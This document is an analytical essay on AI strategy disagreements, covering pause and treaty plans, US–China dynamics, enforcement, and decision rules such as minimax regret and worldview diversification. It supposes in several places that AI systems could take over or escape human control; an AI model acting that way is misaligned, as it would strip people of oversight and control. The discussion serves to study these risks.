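The AI Futures Project sorts possible responses into plans, which Marsh defined in the post that also covered chip registries. The project later added Plan S, a full shutdown, and cites the draft treaty as an example.

| Plan | Who is in charge | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US, China and later other countries | Slow development together under a verified agreement |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | Build a lead of at least a year, sabotage uncooperative projects, then spend the lead on alignment |
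| C | Companies with some concern about alignment | Gather computing power and speed up, hoping to buy time for alignment later |
| D | Companies racing, with an unconcerned leader | Leave the risks to a handful of employees |
| S | Governments that agree to a ban | Stop |

Marsh's central claim is that a takeover, by AI or by people using it, is at most half as likely under Plan A as under Plan B, and that Plans C and D are worse still. Plan B could end with the US imposing its will on the rest of the world, handing control to AI that it does not fully trust, or provoking China into a war. The US could still make a deal, but years of hostile chip production would make that deal harder to verify. Marsh thinks that under Plans C and D, at least one company would be extremely likely to rush into building a misaligned superintelligence. Marsh also considers Plan A the least likely to happen.

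These are judgements, and the value of Plan A depends on how dangerous the alternative is. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. If Plan B is at least twice as dangerous, its risk is 30% or more. On the earlier scale, where a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100,000 units, moving from B to A would be worth at least 15,000 units. Someone who accepted that Plan A halves the risk, but put the risk under Plan B at 0.1%, would value the move at only 50 units.

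The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how Plan A might go. The US and China make a deal in 2029, pause in the mid-2030s when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research so outsiders can check it and competitors can catch up. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built since it began, so nobody can resume the race with far more computing power than before.

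This is a slowdown only by comparison with an intelligence explosion. The economy roughly doubles each year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Supporters of a complete stop have reason to find that alarming. A member of the AI Futures Project granted in the comments on its announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The team's main worry about a full stop is that countries would abandon it.

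### If superintelligence is not close

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, and concedes that people who doubt superintelligence is coming soon should reject it and anything like it. The plan would require inspections, new rules for chips and a bargain with a rival, all to prevent something these people do not expect. One such critic asked why forecasters had learned nothing from the example of radiologists, whose jobs AI was supposed to take.

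Narayanan and Kapoor's objection depends on more than probability. A halt is an extreme form of the restriction they already reject as intrusive and bad for society's defences. If they are right, a halt removes little risk and adds some of its own, so even a high p might not justify it. This argument is weakest if AI improves itself too quickly for society to build those defences.

Erdil is a more revealing case because he expects slower automation than Kokotajlo but takes the danger of an explosion seriously. Patel had planned their November 2026 discussion as a debate but found they agreed on much more than expected. Both thought the gap between their probabilities was not huge, society needs a sensible plan, and the US should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. Kokotajlo also corrected Patel's summary of his view, saying he expects people to lose control of AI within a few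 years unless someone substantially slows the companies down. This is a forecast of what happens without the action he recommends.

They still disagree about pausing, which Erdil thinks is premature. Patel introduced the episode with a line from the conversation: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This argument is about timing, because a country that can manage only one pause may do better to save it until officials know how to use it, provided the explosion does not come first.

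If a pause in 2029 would remove twice as much risk as one today, waiting is better when 2(1 − h) > 1, where h is the probability of an explosion before then. That means waiting is better if h is below 50%. Erdil, at 10–20%, would wait, while Kokotajlo, above 50%, would pause now. If the later pause were only 1.2 times as effective, the cut-off would fall to about 17%, which is within Erdil's range. The effectiveness figures are invented, but they illustrate how two people could both favor a pause and still disagree for years about whether to start it.

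### The fear of a rival's lead

Dario Amodei has put the risk of catastrophe at up to 25%, but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes his reasons in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Amodei thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

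Amodei supports "pacing", under which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after developing it. Lifland likes the idea but wants much more. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay it by about two weeks. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These estimates are very uncertain, but the disagreement is large enough to remain despite the uncertainty. Lifland thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, which is far longer than the American lead over China and so would probably require an international deal.

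Two people can both want to slow AI down but disagree by years about how much. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. Under this plan, the US would fall back on Plan B only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

Whether a pause lets China take the lead depends partly on where Chinese progress comes from. Kokotajlo thinks much of it builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. That is plausible for a short pause, but less so for a long one, during which Chinese developers could learn to advance without American work to build on.

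Commentators disagree about whether China would accept a deal. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that an enforced tie would suit the country that is behind. Critics whom Mowshowitz quotes reply that no deal is possible, because China will not accept one that keeps it behind and the US will not accept one that gives up its lead. The first signs were poor. When the heads of several American AI companies began calling for a slowdown in September 2026, China described their appeal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

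Fear of China can also be a reason to pause. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Patel (2026) summarises his argument in *Paul Christiano*, saying that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Amodei and Christiano both worry about China getting the technology but draw opposite conclusions about whether to keep going.

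### Enforcing a halt

At a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who had earlier proposed deterrence by sabotage, called for a pause in frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

That seems exaggerated for the first few years. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and that monitoring hardware would add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one. Governments could inspect a few hundred industrial sites without monitoring everyone's laptop.

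The objection gets stronger with time. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over eight years, and ten H200 chips could perform those in a month. Alexander concedes that no verified deal can work once someone can train dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, and that preventing this entirely might require measures that look authoritarian. The draft treaty addresses the problem by banning some research. Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but mainly aims to finish before the deal stops working.

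AI Futures does not think cheating is the most likely way for the deal to fail. Replying to Mowshowitz's post, a member of the team gave a chance of around 10% that a covert project would reach the level of top experts before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then. Someone could accept every technical claim about verification and still reject Plan A because they doubt that two hostile governments will keep a bargain for a decade.

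### The benefits forgone

A pause would also delay any benefits of superintelligence, and perhaps prevent them. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence, so a pause would probably turn into a long AI winter. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

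In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) thinks a permanent halt is unlikely because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to a person on fire who will not let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

Bostrom's figures of 40 years of remaining life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it can illustrate how much the chance of a pause becoming permanent matters. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and that a pause would halve this risk. Launching now gives an average remaining life of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. A successful pause gives 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years, so if the pause has a probability z of becoming permanent, the average is 1,260(1 − z) + 40z, ignoring deaths during the delay. Pausing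 is better only if z is below about 11%. This limit rises to 35% if the risk from launching now is 50%, and falls to 1% if the risk is 2%.

Whether to support a halt therefore depends heavily on both the probability of the risk and a political guess about whether people would restart development. Two people who agree on a 20% risk would take opposite sides if one put the chance of a permanent halt at 5% and the other put it at 30%.

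### High estimates, opposite advice

People's forecasts largely explain whether they consider a halt at all. They explain much less of the disagreement among people who already think the risk is high, and some of those disputes are as sharp as any in the field.

Irving and Alexander disagree about whether one company should pause alone. Alexander argued against it in *Against SURA*. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Alexander's position might still allow a company to promise to pause if others did. Irving thinks such a promise may be harder to get than a unilateral pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behavior, which companies rarely do.

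People who are alarmed about AI disagree even more sharply about research transparency. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish nearly everything about how they train models, so that outsiders can spot danger and nobody can gain power in secret. A commenter on the AI 2040 announcement puts the chance of extinction or loss of control at 98% if the labs continue as they are. This commenter wants to punish researchers who spread new discoveries, because sharing ideas speeds up the field.

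They also differ over whether to work for the companies. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The next month, Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

A higher or lower p(doom) would not settle whether a worried employee should stay at an AI company. Someone who stays may expect a race like Plan D, in which a few worried employees are among the only people able to make the models safer. Someone who leaves may think those employees make a reckless company look responsible, help it build better products and have too little power to stop it. They disagree about how much influence an insider has and how far to trust management to listen. Christiano's position is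 harder to classify. According to Mowshowitz, he gives even odds of disaster if development continues at full speed, yet he has joined the board of a company that he wants to slow down.

People are similarly divided over how far to trust governments. Lifland wants officials to be able to block the training of a dangerous model, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. Hodak's fear of surveillance is a reason not to give officials that power. Marsh is somewhere in between. He wants a government strong enough to make a deal but worries that under Plan B its leaders could use secrecy to amass power.

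### RAND's search for common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and three colleagues at RAND (March 2026) hope to turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies. They propose that, to realise the benefits of AI, humanity needs an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps rival powers stable enough for anyone to build that ecosystem.

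The most useful part is the link between the risk of war and the risk of losing control of AI. A safety plan fails if it frightens a rival into war, and even a stable balance of power fails if people lose control of their AI systems. This link counts against Plan B as Marsh describes it, and it gives people working on alignment and deterrence a reason to check each other's proposals.

The two prerequisites, though, are a mostly nominal basis for agreement on a halt. Lifland could read the security architecture as a treaty with China, Amodei as a lasting democratic lead, and Hendrycks as a credible threat of sabotage. Supporters of a shutdown might object that the goal assumes people can coexist with superintelligence, which they dispute.

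"Meaningful agency" is just as open to interpretation. Near the end of Plan A, governments give the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons to AI systems they are confident are aligned, while people continue to make ordinary policy. Alexander sees this as protection against coups and reckless leaders. Many of the national security practitioners who want a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons would see it as the loss of agency that the RAND researchers want to prevent.

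## What robust actions cost in expected value

People with low forecasts have little reason to accept a halt, and people with high ones disagree about which version they want. One response is to set halt proposals aside and work on measures that every side accepts, such as basic security. This avoids the dispute, but each side may give up something it considers much better.

Suppose a funder can spend one unit of money on any of three projects. Project R trains government staff to evaluate AI models, which is useful however fast AI progresses. Project F is a crash research programme inside the leading AI companies. It helps a great deal if progress is fast, but mostly intensifies the race between the companies if progress is slow. Project S brings university students into the field, who will be ready in time only if progress is slow.

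| Project | Payoff if fast | Payoff if slow | Value to someone 80% sure of fast progress | Value to someone 5% sure of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 20 | −2 | 15.6 | −0.9 |
| S | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

For the person who is 80% sure of fast progress, F has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 2 = 15.6. For the person who is 5% sure, S has an expected value of 0.95 × 8 = 7.6. Both accept R, but neither ranks it first. If they settle on R, the first person gives up 11.6 units of expected value and the second gives up 3.6.

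R is never the best choice, whatever probability p a forecast gives to fast progress. F is worth 22p − 2 and S is worth 8 − 8p, so both are worth 5.33 when p is one-third. F is worth more than that at higher probabilities and S is worth more at lower ones, while R is worth only 4.

R is robust across worldviews because it is better than doing nothing in both cases, but by the same standard, a project with a value of 0.1 in both cases is robust too.

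### Choosing without a forecast

A supporter of R might answer that nobody knows p. Some decision rules do not need it. Under *maximin*, the funder chooses the option whose worst possible result is best. The worst results are 4 for R, −2 for F and 0 for S, so that option is R.

Another rule uses *regret*, which is how much worse an option does than the best available option would have done in the same circumstances. Under *minimax regret*, people choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

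| Project | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| F | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| S | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The funder now chooses F. Maximin and minimax regret are both cautious rules that use no probabilities, but minimax regret guards against missing a very good result as well as against getting a bad one, while maximin guards only against the bad one.

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes a third rule, *robust satisficing*, as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then looking for the option that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. If a payoff of 3 is good enough, R meets the standard in both cases, while the other two projects each meet it in only one. If the standard is 5, R doesn't meet it in either case.

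Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND built a method called *robust decision making* around this idea. It is related to the stress tests that the Californian water agency ran on its plan. Lempert (2025) warns in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, in problems like climate change.

*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), describes an early application in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and the two together. They chose 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent an unmanageable number of possible futures. They then found the five factors that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret as those factors varied.

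They also mapped which policy did best at different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions. The combined policy was better than the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large. In a similar map of the three AI projects, S would be best at probabilities below one-third and F at probabilities above it. R would not be best at any probability.

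Analysts who use robust decision making usually call a strategy robust if its regret is small across many futures. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small the regret has to be. If the limit is 5, R passes only when progress is slow. If the limit is 10, only F passes in both cases. R therefore counts as robust against a fixed standard of 3, but not under either limit on regret.

Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, partly because regret depends on which other options are available. If someone proposed a project with a value of 30 when progress was fast, R's regret under fast progress would rise from 16 to 26, even though R would do as much good as before. Regret is also a poor measure of catastrophes. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, no one's choice would involve any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

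### Forecasts as voters

Mogensen and Thorstad use an election to explain why anyone would look for a good enough option instead of the best one. Each probability that the evidence allows is a voter. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which voters back every option they find acceptable, rather than plurality voting, in which they back only their favorite.

Suppose the evidence allows any probability of fast progress from 5% to 80%, and each counts equally.

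| Project | Ranked first | Acceptable if the standard is 3 | Acceptable if the standard is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| F | 62% | 76% | 64% |
| S | 38% | 77% | 43% |

R wins an approval vote if the standard is 4 or lower and gets no votes if it is higher. Two people who both say they want robust measures could therefore disagree completely about R because one has a slightly higher standard for an acceptable measure.

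Approval voting has the advantage of keeping similar options from taking votes from each other. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix and its supporters split equally between them, the tax wins a plurality vote with 40%. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve the other. This matters for policy because anyone can divide a proposal into as many versions as they like.

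But counting forecasts in this way may bring back the probabilities that the method was supposed to avoid. Giving equal weight to every forecast from 5% to 80% looks very much like believing that they are all equally likely to be right. Someone who believed that should put the chance of fast progress at the average, 42.5%. At that probability F is worth 7.35, so they should choose F over R.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if the evidence supports only a range, no figure within it is the correct one, so the share of figures that favor an option is not a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and they think it fails when analysts count possible futures instead of possible forecasts, because exactly one of those futures will happen. Researchers in the field also tend to describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests they think a correct figure exists.

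### Paying for both bets

The funder can split the money between projects. Putting 40% into F and 60% into S yields 0.4 × 20 = 8 if progress is fast, and 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4 if it is slow. This split is never worse than R and is twice as good if progress is fast.

Any split that gives F between 20% and 40% of the money pays at least 4 in both cases. Giving F about 27% pays about 5.3 in either case, so even someone who cares only about the worst case should prefer that split to R. A better split exists because R isn't the best choice at any probability. When returns are constant and the options are few, some mix of the other options always beats an option that is never best.

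The two people can both prefer the 40/60 split to R without agreeing on a forecast. By their own estimates, the split is worth 7.2 to the first person and 4.2 to the second, compared with 4 for R. But the second person has to accept that 40% of the money goes to a project they think does more harm than good. R avoids this, which may be why coalitions tend to look for measures like it.

The comparison assumes that a project's returns do not diminish as it grows. Suppose instead that each further unit spent on F or S achieves half as much as the one before, while nobody has yet spent anything on R.

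| Next unit of money | First unit | Second unit | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, to the person at 80% | 15.6 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| S, to the person at 5% | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

The first unit spent on R is worth 4. After two units have gone to F and one to S, both people would therefore spend the next unit on R, even though neither has changed their forecasts. The case for R is weaker in a new field, where the best specialised projects still lack money.

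Some projects instead need a minimum size to work. A system that tracks two-fifths of the world's chips may achieve little, because smugglers can use the rest. If F needs at least half a unit to accomplish anything when progress is fast, the 40/60 split yields nothing when progress is fast. Giving F half the money or more yields at most 3 when progress is slow, so no split is as good as R in both cases.

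The comparison also assumes that the projects do not undermine each other. A government that races China while trying to negotiate a joint slowdown may do both badly. If the conflict between F and S reduces the payoff by 2 units, the 40/60 split yields 6 or 2, and no split guarantees more than about 3.3. Someone worried about the worst case should then return to R. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly against a compromise between restricting AI and building resilience, because they think each policy weakens the other.

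Conflict between the projects makes R better than a compromise, but the first person would still value F alone at 15.6.

### Worldview diversification

The funder Open Philanthropy has used a much larger version of this split. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why the organization, which Karnofsky then helped to lead, put significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible instead of only its best guess. Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving. One might favor charities for the global poor, another farm animal welfare, and another reducing the risk of global catastrophe.

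*Worldview diversification* allows grants that are not worthwhile under some worldviews. Someone who thinks chickens do not matter morally would see no value in campaigns to free hens from cages. But on Karnofsky's figures, a person who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's would think those campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charity. A funder who made only grants that both people considered worthwhile could not fund the campaigns.

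The large difference is also an argument against diversifying. If acting on one worldview would do 10,000 times as much good as acting on the others if it is right, even a 1% chance that it is right gives it the highest expected value. Karnofsky answers that thoughtful people who know the arguments still disagree, and that after accounting for this disagreement he considers the plausible worldviews roughly comparable in expected value.

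Diminishing returns then favor spreading the money. Karnofsky guesses that, past a certain point, spending ten times as much on a cause accomplishes only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good if spent on the best one and 1 unit if spent on any other. Spending everything on the best achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units, while dividing the money equally achieves 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.

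He also imagines that people with different values might agree, before they know which of them will be rich, that whoever gets the money should spend some of it on everyone's causes. If ten times the money does only twice the good, a rich person who keeps a tenth of the money for their own cause still does half the good they could have done for it, and everyone else does far better than they would have with nothing.

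Karnofsky does not recommend diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year or less, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. The second exception matters a great deal for AI because the same measure saves 200 times as much in expectation when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.1%. A funder who gives the two forecasts equal weight, and has no doubts about values, would therefore act almost entirely on the higher one. Diversification makes more sense when people disagree about what matters, or about whether a measure would work at all.

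### Reasons to choose R anyway

The usual reason for preferring robust measures is that probabilities are unreliable. The philosopher John Broome advises policymakers facing climate change to make their best estimates and maximise expected value. The worry, as Mogensen and Thorstad explain, is that a policy that looks best on one estimate could be disastrous on others that the evidence does not rule out.

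In the example, however, the forecasts can be badly wrong without making R the better choice. F has a higher expected value than R whenever the chance of fast progress is above 27%, and S has a higher expected value than R whenever it is below 50%. The first person would still do better with F than with R if the chance were 30% rather than 80%, and the second would still do better with S than with R if it were 45% rather than 5%.

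Uncertainty about payoffs is a better reason to choose R. If F did 20 units of harm rather than 2 when progress was slow, it would be worth more than R only if the probability of fast progress were above 60%. People who cannot tell whether a measure helps or harms have more reason to choose R than people who are unsure only about timelines. A plan that copes with every future its designers considered may also do better in futures they did not consider. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this last argument but are not sure they endorse it.

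Coalition size matters most for laws, because they need enough support to pass, whereas a foundation can fund F and S on its own. Suppose R has a 90% chance of becoming law, but the 40/60 package has only a 40% chance because each side fears that the other will abandon the deal once the part it wants is in force. R then has an expected value of 3.6 for each person, while the package has an expected value of 2.9 for the first and 1.7 for the second.

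But the first person would do better to campaign for F alone if it had more than about a 23% chance of passing, since 0.23 × 15.6 is also about 3.6. The second would do better to campaign for S alone if its chance were above 47%. Joining a broad coalition makes sense for people who think one measure is far better than the rest mainly when that measure has little chance of passing.

R may also keep options open. Officials who can evaluate models will be equally useful whether regulators face an emergency or have decades. Karnofsky similarly argues for diversification because a funder with staff in many causes can quickly expand its work on any of them when its views change. This supports spending on transferable skills, through either a measure like R or a mix of specialised projects, but it does not support every measure that all sides accept.

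The main drawback of requiring unanimity is that it favors weak measures. Each worldview added to a coalition can only shorten the list of measures that everyone accepts. Ambitious measures are likely to be dropped first, because a measure that does a lot of good under one worldview often does harm under another, as F does.

Mogensen and Thorstad object to a stricter version of this requirement, which allows an option only if it is the best at every probability consistent with the evidence. In the carbon tax study, that version would probably rule out every policy. The weaker requirement, that a measure be better than doing nothing under every worldview, is easier to meet, but it can still exclude a measure that is essential under every worldview except the most sceptical.

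### Planning for a particular date

People who work on AI safety face the same choice over timelines. They can prepare for AGI in two years or in twenty, or look for work that helps in either case. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates the probability of a scenario from its *leverage*, the good a strategy would do if that scenario happened. It compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

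Many people think short timelines offer more leverage because the danger is greater and fewer people will have had time to work on it. Forethought adds that money, expertise and understanding have time to grow if timelines are longer. Some strategies are useful only if timelines are long. Outreach to high school students would do little by 2027, and a candidate elected to state office needs years to reach a more powerful one.

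Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future it saves is a good one. Two of the note's contributors estimate that the future would be 30–50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more valuable than if it comes in 2045. They think very rapid progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a long wait gives authoritarian governments more influence. They admit that they could have ranked the three dates differently on another day.

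Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 2 percentage points in the 2027 world but only 1 point in the 2035 world. If the future is worth 1 in the 2027 world and 1.5 in the 2035 world, the researcher's work is worth 2 in the first and 1.5 in the second. They should plan for 2027 if they think it is at least three-quarters as likely as 2035.

Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may have the most leverage on short timelines. It suggests that funders focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. It tentatively suggests that people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover plan for about 2045. So even people with identical forecasts might plan for different dates, depending on what they can contribute.

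Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, recommends planning for the whole range of dates. He cites a forecast by Kokotajlo that implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in about two-thirds of cases. Ord's own median was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Wiblin, who interviewed him in August 2026, reports the same median, though Ord could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

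Slow projects can still be worthwhile when transformative AI could arrive at any of a wide range of dates. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He wants governments to do more to hedge against early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

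One commenter on Ord's essay argued that current work doesn't hedge well even against AI arriving early. The commenter thought that too many people are trying to solve alignment and too few are trying to delay advanced AI, while researchers working on other problems tacitly assume there will be years to use their results.

Another commenter, who gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, argued that most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter wrote that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if AGI comes early. If that is true of F, its payoff when progress is slow might be 2 instead of −2. Its expected value would then be 2.9 even for the person who gives fast progress a 5% chance, and F would itself be robust across worldviews.

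How often this is true depends on the work. Someone who learns to test models quickly keeps the skill even if AGI turns out to be twenty years away, but a company that speeds up its research because it expects a rival to reach AGI first cannot undo the speedup if the forecast was wrong.
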